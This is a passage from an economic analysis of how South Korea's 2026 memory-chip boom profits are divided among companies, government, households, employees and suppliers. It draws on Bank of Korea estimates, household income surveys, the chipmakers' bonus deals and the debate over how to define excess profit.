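A yearly dividend depends on the chip profits lasting. Suppose the chipmakers pay 100 won in tax in a boom year and the government promises citizens 20 won every year. If tax falls in line with profit, the price fall of a third would reduce the tax to about 54 won, and the dividend would take 37 percent of it. After a 51 percent price fall, it would take 69 percent. In a year like 2023, when the companies made losses, the government would have to find nearly all of the money elsewhere while a weak economy was reducing its other revenue.

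If Goldman is right and prices in 2028 return to roughly their 2026 average, the government could afford a modest yearly dividend out of ordinary taxes on chip profits. It probably couldn't rely on excess tax revenue, because its budget would already account for the higher profits by then.

The government could also promise citizens a share of chip tax revenue instead of a fixed sum, so payments would fall in bad years. That would protect the budget, but people could not plan around the payments.

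Oh Jong-hyeon of the Korea Institute of Public Finance wrote in *Nara Economy* that the more temporary the revenue, the safer it is to choose spending that the government can reverse. On the evidence of late 2026, that rule favours Kim's suggestions of paying down debt and giving young people start-up capital, which the government can do in a good year and stop in a bad one. Kim also suggested higher pensions and a basic income for farmers, but the government would still have to pay for those in the next slump.

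## How the gains are divided among companies, government and households

Kim Yong-beom's case for a people's dividend also depended on who receives the chip profits. He had predicted that shareholders, key engineers and Seoul-area property owners would gain far more than the middle class. By early December, the Bank of Korea had published several studies tracing where the money went, and the statistics agency had surveyed household incomes up to September, which provided enough evidence to check his prediction.

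### The estimate of 576 trillion won

The Bank's note of 29 November comes closest to a direct test. In it, the Bank's economists estimated how much more value added companies would produce in 2026 than in an ordinary year. A company's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the goods and services used up in producing it. If a chipmaker sells chips for 100 won and spends 30 won on wafers, gases and electricity, its value added is 70 won. Part of that goes to employees as pay, and the rest is operating surplus, which has to cover taxes, interest, dividends and new machines.

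*반도체 초과이익 576조원, 기업으로 57% 정부로 31%* (이, 2026) reports that South Korean companies outside the financial sector produced 1,747 trillion won of value added in 2025, and that the Bank expects 2,392 trillion in 2026. The Bank attributed 576 trillion of the 645 trillion increase to the chip boom. The remaining 69 trillion, growth of about 4 percent, is what companies would have added if they had followed the trend of the past ten years.

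Nobody can observe what would have happened without the boom, but the choice of trend makes little difference to the estimate. Assuming normal growth of 5 percent instead of 4 would shrink the excess by about 17 trillion won, or 3 percent of the total.

Crediting chips with everything above the trend is more questionable, because the estimate covers every non-financial company, and some outside the chip industry also had a good year. In its November review, the Korea Development Institute (KDI, 2026) pointed to strong exports of electrical equipment, steel and other metals for AI data centres. "AI boom" may therefore describe the 576 trillion won better than "chip boom".

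The 576 trillion also differs from the "excess profit" that politicians argued about in May, although 이's headline uses that term for it. The figure includes pay, and operating surplus is larger than the operating profit companies report because depreciation has not been deducted.

### From pay and profit to the final shares

The Bank first divided the 576 trillion won of additional value added into 55 trillion of pay and 520 trillion of operating surplus (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Employees thus received about 10 percent, although companies' value added usually divides about evenly between pay and surplus. According to the Bank, companies can't adjust wages and staff numbers quickly, so most of an unusual increase goes to profit first (홍, 2026, *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*).

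That is enough to change how the whole corporate sector's value added is divided. If half of the ordinary 1,816 trillion won goes to pay, adding 55 trillion brings total pay to 963 trillion, or 40 percent of the value added in 2026. 이 (2026) reported in *신현송 "올해 명목 GDP 3000조 넘을 것"⋯반도체 영업이익 700조 육박* that the Bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, gave the same 40-to-60 ratio on 26 November.

박 and 김 (2026), in *반도체 초호황의 역설…GDP에서 '노동 몫' 역대 최저*, calculated from official data that employees' pay fell from 47.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2025 to 41.1 percent a year later, the lowest since comparable figures began in 2010. Operating surplus, which in these figures includes the earnings of the self-employed, rose from 43.9 percent to 51.9 percent. During the chip boom of 2016 to 2018, the gap between the two never exceeded 3 percentage points. Employees' share of GDP can fall even when their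 pay rises, if profits rise much faster.

Taxes, interest and dividends then move some of the money again. The Bank expects the following result for 2026.

| Final recipient | Trillion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 328 | 57% |
| Government | 177 | 31% |
| Households | 41 | 7% |
| Financial institutions and recipients abroad | 30 | 5% |

Even with dividends included, households gain less than the 55 trillion won of additional pay, because income tax takes a large part of it. Most of the extra pay is bonuses for technology workers, who pay relatively high tax rates. Shared equally, 41 trillion won would be about 800,000 won for each person in the country.

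The last 5 percent goes to financial institutions and abroad, according to *한은 "반도체 초과 부가가치 576조..기업이 57%, 가계 몫은 7%"* (정, 2026). 홍 describes it as money that will reach investment and consumption later, but the Bank expects that of the other shares too. The share going abroad is small, even though foreign investors own about half of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, because the two companies have paid out little so far. The Bank calculated from their accounts for the first half of 2026 that 51 percent of their excess operating surplus went into financial assets, 29 percent to corporate tax, 12 percent into buildings and equipment, and only 8 percent to dividends.

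The companies' 57 percent still belongs to their shareholders, who may receive it later as dividends or through a higher share price. The government's 31 percent can also reach households later through benefits, public services or lower debt. So the 7 percent is only what households receive in 2026, and their eventual share could be much larger. Their share could also rise in the 2027 figures, because Samsung and SK hynix pay most of their 2026 bonuses that year.

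### How much companies save

The Bank expects companies to invest 62 trillion won of their 328 trillion in buildings and equipment this year and to save the other 266 trillion, or 81 percent, in forms such as cash and deposits. Of the total 576 trillion won, 77 percent would go into financial assets in 2026 and only 0.9 percent, or about 5 trillion won, into household consumption. Households would therefore spend roughly an eighth of what they receive.

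Companies may invest the savings later. In the Bank's data on listed companies, those that held 10 percent more cash at the end of one year tended to invest 1.5 to 1.7 percent more in the next. At the end of June, Samsung and SK hynix held about twice as much cash as their long-term average. If the pattern holds for an increase this large, which is a big assumption, their investment would rise by 11 to 17 percent. The extra investment would be useful, but small compared with the amount of cash.

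South Korean companies also saved heavily in 2015 and 2016, when cheap oil cut their costs, but they didn't invest much of that money because the world economy was weak and new factories looked unprofitable. The Bank expects companies to invest more of their savings this time because the profits come from strong demand and large building projects are already planned. But technology companies now account for 46 percent of equipment investment in manufacturing. If AI customers cut their orders, the companies with most of the cash would have the least reason to invest it.

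### The two chipmakers and the rest of South Korean business

On 30 November the Bank published a separate study of AI supply chains, in which it called the upswing a "concentrated boom". Listed companies' combined operating profit in the first three quarters was 473.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, and Samsung and SK hynix accounted for 384.1 trillion won, or 81 percent, of the increase, according to 홍 (2026), in *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다*. The combined profit of the other listed companies also rose, by 89 trillion won.

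The two companies' sales in the first half of 2026 were 3.2 times as high as in the first half of 2023, but their staff grew only 6 percent, from 156,000 to 165,000. Early 2023 was in the middle of a slump, which makes the growth in sales look larger. Because most of the recent growth came from higher prices, the companies didn't need many more people.

Average pay per employee rose 97.3 percent over the three years at SK hynix and 23.5 percent at Samsung, and the bonuses due in 2027 will widen the pay gap with other employers. Kim was right about the engineers, but the two companies employ only about 0.6 percent of the country's workers.

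Suppliers received a smaller share than in other export industries. For every 100 won of AI-related exports, other South Korean businesses gained 18.2 won of value added, compared with an average of 34 won across the five main export industries. One reason is that chipmakers buy more from abroad. South Korean products made up 54.5 percent of the chip industry's inputs in 2020 and 40.8 percent in 2024. In contrast, Lee In-ro, a researcher at the Bank, said Taiwan can supply more of what its exporters need because it designs, manufactures, packages and tests chips at home.

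Higher chip prices also reduce the suppliers' share of export value, even if the suppliers earn as much as before. Suppose a chip sells for 100 won and contains 20 won of South Korean parts. If the chip's price doubles, the parts' share falls from 20 percent to 10 percent, but the supplier still earns 20 won. The effect can be large. As the chip industry came out of its slump, value added rose from 18.9 percent of its output in 2023 to 50.3 percent in 2024, according to 홍 (2026), in *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락*. The suppliers' low share is good evidence that they did not benefit from the price rise, but it doesn't show that they lost business.

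AI exports also support relatively few jobs, which limits how many workers can benefit from the boom through employment. A billion won of AI exports supports 1.5 jobs at suppliers and service companies, compared with an average of 3.2 for the main export industries and 4.3 for cars. Chips generate 64.9 percent of the value added that the Bank traced to AI exports, but only 16.6 percent of the jobs.

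### Spending in the chip towns

Consumer spending was up to 4 percent higher in places with many chip workers, such as Icheon, Hwaseong and Cheongju, than elsewhere, according to a study the Bank published on 31 August. These are the places where the gains should show up first if they are spreading. The Bank estimated the additional spending at about 1.1 trillion won from the start of 2025 to June 2026, and expected it to reach 1.7 trillion by the end of the year (홍, 2026, *삼전닉스 성과급이 소비 살렸다…올해까지 1.7조 효과*).

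This is the clearest evidence that chip money reaches local businesses, but the amounts are small. The extra spending raised GDP by about 0.03 percent in 2026. The Bank expects it to raise GDP by 0.08 to 0.12 percent in 2027, when it thinks bonuses will be about five times as large. That would add at most 0.09 percentage points to growth, according to Money Today.

Workers also spend a smaller share of their bonuses as the bonuses grow. Their additional spending equalled 27 percent of after-tax bonuses in 2025 and 21 percent in 2026. Much of it went on cars, furniture, appliances and department-store goods. Local cafés and hairdressers gain less from these purchases than from weekly customers.

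Spending rose more in Cheongju than in Icheon, although both have many chip workers. Lee Jae-ho, an economist at the Bank, said this was because Icheon is close to the Seoul area and more people there had bought homes in southern Gyeonggi, the province around the capital. That fits Kim's prediction about property owners, but one comparison between two towns can't show how much chip bonuses have raised house prices around Seoul.

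### Household incomes in the third quarter

Average household income was 5.48 million won a month in the third quarter of 2026, 0.8 percent more than a year earlier. *가구당 월평균 소득 548만원…13분기 연속 증가* (김, 2026) reports that prices rose 2.9 percent over the same period, so real income fell 2.1 percent. Real GDP grew 3.4 percent.

Most of the fall in real household income had nothing to do with chips, so it supports Kim less strongly than it appears to. In the third quarter of 2025, the government gave everyone consumption coupons worth between 100,000 and 500,000 won each over two rounds. A year later there were no coupons, and income from public benefits dropped 15.4 percent (김, 2026, *GDP 3.4% 성장에도 가계 실질소득 2년반 만에 감소…하위 20% 근로소득 9.2%↓*). If households' income from all transfers had stayed the same, their total income would have risen by about 2.2 percent. Prices rose more than that, but real income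 would have fallen by well under 1 percent.

Income from work is a better guide to whether the boom is reaching people.

| Change from a year earlier | All households | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | +0.8% | −2.7% | +1.4% |
| Income from work | +3.6% | −9.2% | +4.9% |

The average increase of 3.6 percent is only slightly more than inflation, and the timing of a holiday probably raised it. Many employers pay a bonus at Chuseok, the autumn holiday, which fell in September in 2026 but in October in 2025. Households in the poorest fifth earned 9.2 percent less from work, but they earn little from it, so their average fell by only about 25,000 won a month, to 248,000 won. Income from small businesses also fell, by 1.4 percent across all households.

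Households' disposable income, what remains after taxes, social insurance, interest and similar payments, also fell, by 1.7 percent on average. For the poorest tenth it fell 8.2 percent, its largest drop in more than five years, while for the richest tenth it rose (Edaily, *소득 하위 10% '쓸 수 있는 돈' 8.2% 줄어*, 2026). Even households headed by a regular employee had 0.8 percent less disposable income (Lee, *Disposable income for households with regular workers in Q3 posts 1st drop*, 2026). They earned 1.7 percent more, but their taxes, interest and similar payments rose 10.4 percent.

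The average household's interest costs rose 11 percent. That fits Kim's warning in June about rising interest rates, but households have also been taking on more debt, which would raise their interest payments even if rates had not changed.

The won's recovery left the middle class slightly better off than seemed likely in May. The dollar fell from more than 1,480 won in the first half of the year to the 1,350s in September. The Bank estimates that a 10 percent fall in the dollar raises households' purchasing power by about 0.35 percent, so this fall raised it by only roughly 0.3 percent. Kim had listed a stronger won among the indirect benefits.

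These surveys show that by September the chip boom had not raised most people's incomes much, though they don't show that it made most people poorer. The gap between rich and poor was also widening. After adjusting for household size, the richest fifth had 5.39 times the disposable income of the poorest fifth, up from 5.07 a year earlier.

### Shares as a route to households

Anyone can buy shares in Samsung or SK hynix, so share ownership could in principle spread the profits more widely than wages do. The Bank expects households to receive about 11 trillion won of the two companies' dividends, which the companies plan to increase sharply from the fourth quarter of 2026. But 홍 (2026) reported in *삼전닉스 성과급 60조⋯"100만원 늘때 소비 11만원 증가"* that high earners own most of the shares, although ownership has widened somewhat in recent years.

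Households can also gain from higher share prices, which the 576 trillion won does not include. These gains do little for the wider economy. South Korean households spend only 130 won more for every 10,000 won their shares rise, according to a Bank of Korea study reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Households Spend Only 130 Won for Every 10,000 Won Earned*. The figure in the United States and Europe is 300 to 400 won. The Bank's economists noted that South Koreans own relatively few shares, that the wealthy own most of them, and that people regard gains as temporary.

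By late November, shares in Samsung and SK hynix were far below their records. Anyone who bought either stock near its peak had lost money, even though the year was the most profitable in each company's history. The Bank of Korea estimated that households as a whole lost money on shares in the third quarter, and it linked those losses to weaker sales of leisure services and at department stores.

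The public's broadest stake in Samsung and SK hynix is indirect, through the National Pension Service, which runs the public pension scheme. The service is one of the largest shareholders in both companies and owned roughly 7 to 8 percent of each in the years before the boom. Most South Korean workers pay into the scheme, including many who own no shares directly.

But a good year for the fund doesn't raise anyone's pension, because the law sets pensions by a formula based on earnings and years of contributions. Higher returns only make the money last longer. After a pension reform in 2025, the government projected that the fund would run out in 2064 if it earned 4.5 percent a year, and in 2071 if it earned 5.5 percent. Younger workers would thus benefit most from higher chip profits, since they might otherwise have to pay higher contributions or taxes decades from now. The gain also depends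 on what the shares are worth when the fund sells them.

National accounts normally treat public pension funds as part of government, so the 7 percent attributed to households probably excludes their indirect stake through these funds. Including it would make the gains look more widely shared but would not give households more to spend in 2027.

### The Bank's case for a delayed spread

The Bank of Korea agrees that the gains are concentrated so far but argues that they will spread with time. Governor Shin said the profits return to the economy mainly through corporate tax, bonuses and dividends, and that the rest would go to investment or dividends in the next year or two. Choi I-seul, who worked on supply chains at the Bank, said the number of jobs would not necessarily stay low.

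The chip boom of the 2010s is a precedent for this. Companies at first mostly raised pay and only later hired more people. After that boom, spending also shifted from goods to services. In August the Bank had already forecast that the benefits would reach consumption and employment in 2027.

A delay in spending may explain why households have spent so little, but it doesn't change who receives the money. If SK hynix engineers save their bonuses this year and spend them next year, consumption will rise, but other people will gain only if that spending or new investment creates work for them. Lee Dong-ryeol, who heads the Bank of Korea's research department, said that employment might not rise much in 2027 because chipmaking needs few workers, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"*.

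The Bank's forecasts suggest that government spending spreads the money faster than bonuses do. In October it estimated that about 20 trillion won of additional payments to pensioners, families with children and poor households would raise consumption growth in 2027 by 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points, while about 60 trillion won of chip bonuses would raise it by only 0.1 to 0.15 points. Income tax on the bonuses explains part of the difference, and people with little money also spend a larger share of what they receive.

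The household survey for early 2027 will be the first test of the Bank's argument, because the large bonuses arrive around then. Income from work will probably jump for the richest fifth, but the argument holds only if it also rises faster than prices for middle-income and poorer households by the second half of the year. Total income would be a poor measure, since new government payments could raise it even if the boom had created no work outside the chip industry. The statistics agency recommends judging inequality by a fuller annual survey, which should cover 2026 incomes when it appears at the end of 2027.

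Employment at suppliers, equipment makers and builders should also grow, and companies should invest much more than 19 percent of their gains. Pay's share of GDP is a less reliable sign, because it would recover if wages caught up with profits, but also if memory prices collapsed and profits fell as a result.

Profits take a while to turn into consumption and investment, but a fall in memory prices would hit the economy quickly because so much depends on two companies, according to a Herald Business report on the Bank's November study. If Goldman Sachs is right that ordinary DRAM prices will fall in 2028, the gains have about a year to spread before then.

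## Who has a claim on the profits: shareholders, employees, suppliers and the public

The Bank of Korea expects companies to keep 57 percent of the chip boom's gains in 2026. Whether they should depends on who else has a claim. Companies first pay suppliers, employees and lenders, because they have contracts, and then pay tax. Shareholders own whatever remains, so economists call them residual claimants. In a bad year they may get nothing, but in 2026 the remainder was so large that unions, suppliers' advocates and politicians all asked for part of it.

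### Shareholders and the companies

Lee Jun-il, an accounting professor at Kyung Hee University, defends shareholders' claim on the profits in Dragoman's *What the Shareholders’ Backlash Means*. If a company fails, its shareholders lose only the money they put in, and if it succeeds, they take everything left over. He argues that this arrangement persuades people to fund risky projects, and asks who would otherwise spend tens of trillions of won on chip plants. He accepts that employees, suppliers and local communities also take risks. But in his view, limits on dismissal, priority for unpaid wages and support for small businesses already protect them, and the government should improve those protections if they are too weak.

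The argument from past losses is weaker than it sounds. SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023, but in early 2026 it was earning that much in less than three weeks. Samsung kept paying dividends through the slump. Its *Shareholder Return* puts total dividends for 2021 to 2023 at 29.4 trillion won, an average of 9.8 trillion a year. Samsung promised the same regular annual dividend for 2024 to 2026, and for those years it also promised to return half of its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, tax and investment.

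Many people who owned the shares in 2023 have since sold them. The new owners have a claim because they paid for the right to future profits, often at a much higher price. If the government took the excess profits now, they would bear the loss, while former owners who sold at high prices would keep their gains.

The companies also say they need the money for new plants. At the end of June, Samsung Group and SK Group pledged to invest 4,755 trillion won (about $3 trillion) in chips and AI infrastructure, according to Nam (2026), in *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits' despite investment pledge*. That is about 11 times what the two chipmakers earned in the first nine months of 2026, but the total is hard to judge without a schedule. Spread over 20 years, it would come to 238 trillion won a year, which the chipmakers could easily afford at current profits, while over ten years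 it would be 476 trillion won a year, more than they earned in those nine months.

An industry official told Nam that calls to share excess profits could weaken the incentive to invest, and a levy could have that effect. But Samsung and SK hynix have put far more of the windfall into financial assets than into buildings and equipment, so a shortage of cash isn't holding back investment in 2026. The companies' stronger argument is that they will need savings to keep building during the next slump.

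Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor at the science university KAIST, was a vice chairman of President Lee's own committee on regulatory reform, but he opposed the people's dividend. Newspim reported on 15 May that he thought it came from a "feudal" idea of the company and infringed the rights of the market and shareholders.

His objection doesn't work against a dividend paid out of tax the companies already owe, but it is much stronger against some ideas that followed. Oh Jun-ho, head of the Basic Income Policy Institute, wrote that the discussion should "go beyond additional tax revenue", and mentioned proposals for public shareholdings and higher corporate taxes on the largest companies. A higher tax would leave less for shareholders, though the National Assembly has the power to impose one. If the state took shares without paying for them, it would be taking property.

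### Bonuses at SK hynix and Samsung

Employees had already gained a share of the profits through bargaining. SK hynix used to cap its profit bonus at ten times monthly base pay. In September 2025 it agreed to remove the cap and put 10 percent of its annual operating profit into bonuses for ten years. It would pay 80 percent of each bonus at once and the rest over two years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *10% of Operating Profit Allocated to Performance Bonuses* (2025). The first payout, for 2025, came to about 4.5 trillion won. An employee with a salary of 100 million won received a bonus of about 148 million won, The Investor reported.

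Samsung's employees wanted the same. Their existing bonus was 20 percent of "economic value added", which is operating profit after tax minus the return investors expect on their capital. Samsung capped it at half of annual salary, and only managers saw the calculation. The union asked for 15 percent of operating profit with no cap, while management offered 10 percent and wanted to keep the cap.

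The union threatened to strike for 18 days from 21 May. Nearly 48,000 members were due to take part, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* (2026) put the possible losses at up to 100 trillion won. Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon began mediating on the afternoon of 20 May, and the two sides settled about 90 minutes before the deadline. A week later, 73.7 percent of voting members approved the deal.

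| | SK hynix | Samsung chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly bonus pool | 10% of operating profit | 10.5% of operating profit after labour costs, in addition to the old bonus |
| Cap | None | None on the new bonus |
| Form of payment | At least half in shares, the rest in cash | New bonus entirely in shares |
| Duration | Ten years | Ten years |
| Condition | None | Yearly chip profit above 200 trillion won until 2028, then above 100 trillion |
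| Bank of Korea forecast for 2027, per employee | 570 million won | 510 million won |

The profit thresholds come from Human Resources Online's *Samsung Electronics union calls off planned 18-day strike* (2026). Samsung's chip division earned 249 trillion won in the first three quarters, so it has already met the 2026 threshold.

Samsung shares 40 percent of the new pool across the whole chip division and gives the other 60 percent to the profitable units, which in practice means memory. Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved with 73.7 percent support easing strike fears* (2026) estimated that if Samsung earned 340 trillion won in a year, each memory employee would get about 630 million won and each employee in the two loss-making chip units would get about 180 million won. Employees who make phones and appliances would get shares worth 6 million won. The union with more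 members in phones and appliances voted 79 percent against the deal.

Samsung's top payment, which many reports rounded to "up to 600 million won", is due in 2027, although some reports implied that Samsung had already paid it. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 직원, 상반기에만 평균 1.4억…내년엔 달라질 수도*, confirmed in August that employees had not yet received the special bonus. The Bank's forecast of 510 million won is lower partly because it is an average that includes the loss-making units.

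The forecast for SK hynix also looks low compared with the 710 million won that Cho and Song (2026) calculated for a yearly profit of 250 trillion won in *SK Hanik, with '700 Million Performance Bonuses,' Agrees to Pay 60%*. Deferral probably explains the difference, because 80 percent of 710 million is 568 million.

SK hynix changed the form of its bonus this year. It first proposed paying 60 percent in shares, but its production workers rejected the proposal by 25 votes. Under the revised deal, employees take at least half in shares and can choose more (Kim, 2026, *SK Hanik Management and Labor Agree to Lower the Ratio*). Samsung and SK hynix had both settled their bonus policies by 17 September (고, 2026, *성과급 7억 시대"···삼전·하닉, 직원 보상도 '주식'으로*).

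### Whether employees should have a fixed share

The employees' best argument is that they have a contract. Samsung agreed to the bonus because a strike or a loss of engineers to SK hynix could have cost it more. At a yearly profit of 340 trillion won, the new pool would be at most about 36 trillion a year, well below the 100 trillion that a strike might have cost. But the agreement runs for ten years, so its total cost could exceed that of a single strike.

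Lee Jun-il replies that employees have already received their share as wages. He compares them to people who have been served in a food line and cut back in ahead of shareholders who are still waiting. Employees also take less risk, because they keep their salaries when the company makes a loss. Payment in shares narrows this difference a little, because employees lose money if the price falls before they can sell. Samsung's employees can sell a third of their shares at once, another third after one year and the rest after two.

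Employees did not cause most of the increase in profit, which came from higher memory prices. Shareholders did nothing in early 2026 to make memory scarce either, so if luck weakens the employees' claim, it also weakens the shareholders'.

Some shareholders called Samsung's bonus deal illegal. Min Kyung-kwon, who leads a shareholder campaign group, argued that paying employees a fixed share of operating profit is a distribution of profit, which needs shareholders' approval. But tax law treats bonuses as a business expense if they meet certain conditions, and expenses are deducted before profit is calculated. Jang Seok-woo, a lawyer for the metal workers' union, told Dragoman that a court was unlikely to cancel the agreement. Shareholders could still make the bonus harder to pay, because Samsung needs their approval to pay employees with shares it has bought back.

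President Lee took the shareholders' side on the day of the settlement. "It is investors and shareholders who receive a share of operating profit," he said, adding that even investors could not take a fixed percentage before tax. Three weeks later he called for a way to return part of the excess profits to the public. If employees should not take a fixed share before tax, a public claim on profits needs some other justification, such as the power to tax.

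In June the industry ministry considered requiring shareholder votes on large bonuses, according to Herald Business' *Move aims to rein in spread of 'N% of operating profit' bonus*. On 3 September the labour ministry issued guidelines under which companies generally don't have to bargain over bonuses set as a percentage of profit, and unions can't strike for them. Existing agreements remain valid, so employees at Samsung and SK hynix keep a benefit that other unions will struggle to win. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions complained that unions would demand a new amount every year instead, according to Financial News' *Mandatory Bargaining Over 'n% Performance Bonuses' Not Allowed* (2026).

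### The Bank of Korea's warning on inflation

On 17 June the Bank of Korea warned that the bonuses could push up prices. Pringle (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers are being paid such massive bonuses*, explained that companies might pass on higher labour costs and employees might spend more. At the time, the Bank expected inflation of 2.7 percent for the year, against a target of 2 percent, though it attributed most of it to energy prices.

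Bonuses usually do little to raise prices because people know they may not get another. The Bank thought these bonuses might raise prices more because they were unusually large and likely to continue for at least another year, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian.

The Bank's later research suggests that the bonuses would have only a small effect on spending. In October, it estimated that employees spend about 110,000 won of each additional million won in bonuses, 홍 reported. At that rate, the roughly 60 trillion won due in 2027 would add at most 6.6 trillion won to spending. Inflation would be a greater danger if workers elsewhere won similar raises without similar profits to pay for them. By June, car and shipbuilding unions had started asking for a percentage of operating profit, but the September guidelines make it harder for them to get one.

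### Suppliers, contract workers and rural regions

A contract cleaner at a chip plant has no share in either bonus pool. A full-time cleaner paid the 2027 minimum wage of 10,700 won an hour would need about 19 years to earn the average bonus in Samsung's chip division. Kwon Soon-won, who heads the commission that sets the minimum wage, said that cleaning and maintenance workers at partner companies had "also contributed to the performance".

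Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon made the broadest case for these workers. He called the chipmakers' profits "the aggregate gains created by society" and said that nearby communities and the plants' water and electricity suppliers should benefit too. He suggested "social solidarity wages", an idea he took from the Nordic countries (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). Lee Jong-sun, of the state-run Korea Labor and Employment Education Institute, said the aim was to leave suppliers enough money to raise wages.

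The Nordic model is an awkward precedent for sharing chip profits because it left successful companies with more profit. In the 1950s and 1960s, Swedish unions bargained nationally for similar pay for similar work, which narrowed pay gaps by raising wages at weak companies and holding them down at the most profitable ones. A similar system in South Korea would have meant smaller bonuses at SK hynix, and it would have needed another mechanism to move the money to suppliers.

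It is also hard to decide who contributed. A chip industry official interviewed for *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026) asked whether companies that provided furniture or office supplies should count. Suppliers of specialised parts have a stronger case, but their output didn't triple when the price of memory did. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, said current law doesn't allow a third party to decide how much a company's workers should get.

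Former prime minister Chung's more practical proposal is for large companies and their suppliers to agree in advance to share profits above a target. Film studios did this in the 1920s, giving actors and directors lower guaranteed pay in return for part of the profits from a hit. Such agreements reward suppliers for taking a risk and spare the government from judging what each one contributed. But they wouldn't cover profits the chipmakers have already made, and a small supplier may lack the bargaining power to get one. Ahn Jong-ki, of Korea University, would strengthen the incentive to share by giving companies that do so an advantage in public procurement, regulation and tax.

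Unions want to bargain for contract workers directly. The labour ministry's earlier guidelines cited cases in which subcontractors' workers could bargain with the main company over bonuses, according to Financial News (2026). The September guidelines hinder demands for a percentage of profit, but not for higher wages.

In April, Moon Geum-joo made a separate claim for rural regions, on behalf of farmers hurt by free trade agreements, and proposed meeting it by expanding an existing fund for rural communities. The regions may get factories sooner than cash. Lee went to Gwangju, in the southwest, where Samsung and SK hynix announced new plants that are part of his plan to develop areas outside the capital. Building them will create work, but chip plants need few employees once they open.

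### State support and the public's claim

The public helped both companies long before the AI boom. In the late 1980s, a state research institute coordinated a joint project in which Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) developed a new generation of DRAM, and the government paid much of the cost. The project helped South Korean companies catch up with the Japanese manufacturers that then led the industry.

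SK hynix received more direct help. It began as Hyundai's chip business, which took over LG's in 1999 as the government pressed conglomerates to merge overlapping businesses after the Asian financial crisis. By 2001 the company, then called Hynix, could not pay its debts. Its creditors, including several state-owned or state-controlled banks, rescued it by making new loans and exchanging debt for shares.

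The United States and the European Union concluded that South Korea's government had directed the banks' rescue of Hynix, and in 2003 they imposed anti-subsidy duties of about 44 and 35 percent on the company's chips. South Korea challenged the duties at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the banks had made commercial decisions. Anyone who now cites the rescue as public support is therefore closer to the American and European position than to South Korea's at the time. SK Group gained control of the company in 2012.

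In April 2025 the government increased its support package for the chip industry from 26 trillion to 33 trillion won. The package includes low-interest loans and help with power lines. The government also gives chipmakers tax credits for investment.

At a forum on 23 July, Cho Yeon-sung, an economist at Duksung Women's University, argued that this support had laid the groundwork for today's profits and that the country needed a formal way to return some of the benefit to society, iNews24 reported. Oh Jun-ho went further and called for paying part of the excess profits directly to citizens. He says the profits contain a "common share" that the country and its people created.

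This argument is more specific than Kim Yong-beom's appeal to half a century of national effort, and the Hynix rescue is the best example of it. If the state-owned banks had let the company fail, there would probably be no SK hynix profits to divide. But the banks received shares in exchange for their risk and later sold them. The government asked for no share of future profits in return for most of its other support, so it is hard to say how much it could fairly claim now.

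The government does receive tax on these profits. SK hynix's tax on its first-quarter profit was about 11 trillion won, a third of the government's entire 2025 support package, much of which companies have to repay. Corporate tax works somewhat like a shareholding without a vote, because the government automatically receives more when the companies do well. Past support is a good reason to tax chip profits, but it doesn't show that the present rate is too low. Singling out chips would also be inconsistent, because the government has supported many other industries and, as critics told Jung, oil refiners had their own windfalls when oil prices were high.

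It would be fairer for the government to attach conditions to future support. The United States did so in 2023, when it required chipmakers receiving more than $150 million in grants to share some of their profits, up to 75 percent of the grant, if their returns greatly exceeded the forecasts in their applications. Companies knew the terms before they accepted the money, and the agreed forecast defined a normal return. South Korea could set similar terms for new power lines or loans, though this would raise nothing from the profits of 2026.

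### What counts as excess profit

South Korea has no agreed baseline of this kind. At a government forum on 14 July, the labour expert Jung Heung-jun said officials used "excess gains" to mean profits far above a company's own past performance, but had not decided whether to measure operating profit or net profit.

SK hynix's first quarter of 2026 shows how much the choice matters. The amounts are in trillions of won.

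| Measure | Profit | Normal level | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, compared with the quarterly average for 2025 | 37.6 | 11.8 | 25.8 |
| Operating profit after tax, compared with a normal return on capital | 29.6 | 3.0 | 26.6 |
| Operating profit, compared with the same quarter of 2025 | 37.6 | 7.4 | 30.2 |
| Net profit, compared with the same quarter of 2025 | 40.3 | 8.1 | 32.2 |
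| Operating profit, compared with the quarterly average for 2018–2025 | 37.6 | 3.5 | 34.1 |

The normal return on capital of 3 trillion won a quarter is illustrative. It assumes that investors have 120 trillion won in the company and expect 10 percent a year.

The highest estimate of SK hynix's excess profit is about a third larger than the lowest, a difference of 8.3 trillion won in a single quarter. But even by the lowest estimate, more than two-thirds of the company's operating profit was excess. Critics are right that "excess" is a vague term, but by any of these measures the company earned far more than normal in early 2026.

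Finding a rule that works every year is harder. If excess profit were measured against the previous year, a company that earned as much in 2027 as in 2026 would have no excess, even though the boom had continued. A long average avoids this but includes the loss of 2023, which lowers the normal level. A company that suffered a worse slump would therefore appear to have a larger excess in the next boom, and its shareholders would give up more. A fair version would let companies deduct past losses first.

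Net profit is the least suitable measure because investment gains and losses can outweigh earnings from chips. Ten percent of SK hynix's net profit would have been 9.4 trillion won in the second quarter and 4 trillion in the third, even though its operating profit rose by 23 trillion.

Profit above a normal return on capital comes closest to what economists mean by excess profit, because a normal return is what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. But someone has to choose that return. Samsung's employees distrusted their old bonus formula because managers could reduce the bonus by assuming that investors expected more. Raising the assumed return from 10 to 15 percent would lower SK hynix's first-quarter excess profit by only 1.5 trillion won, but in an ordinary year the same change could eliminate the excess.

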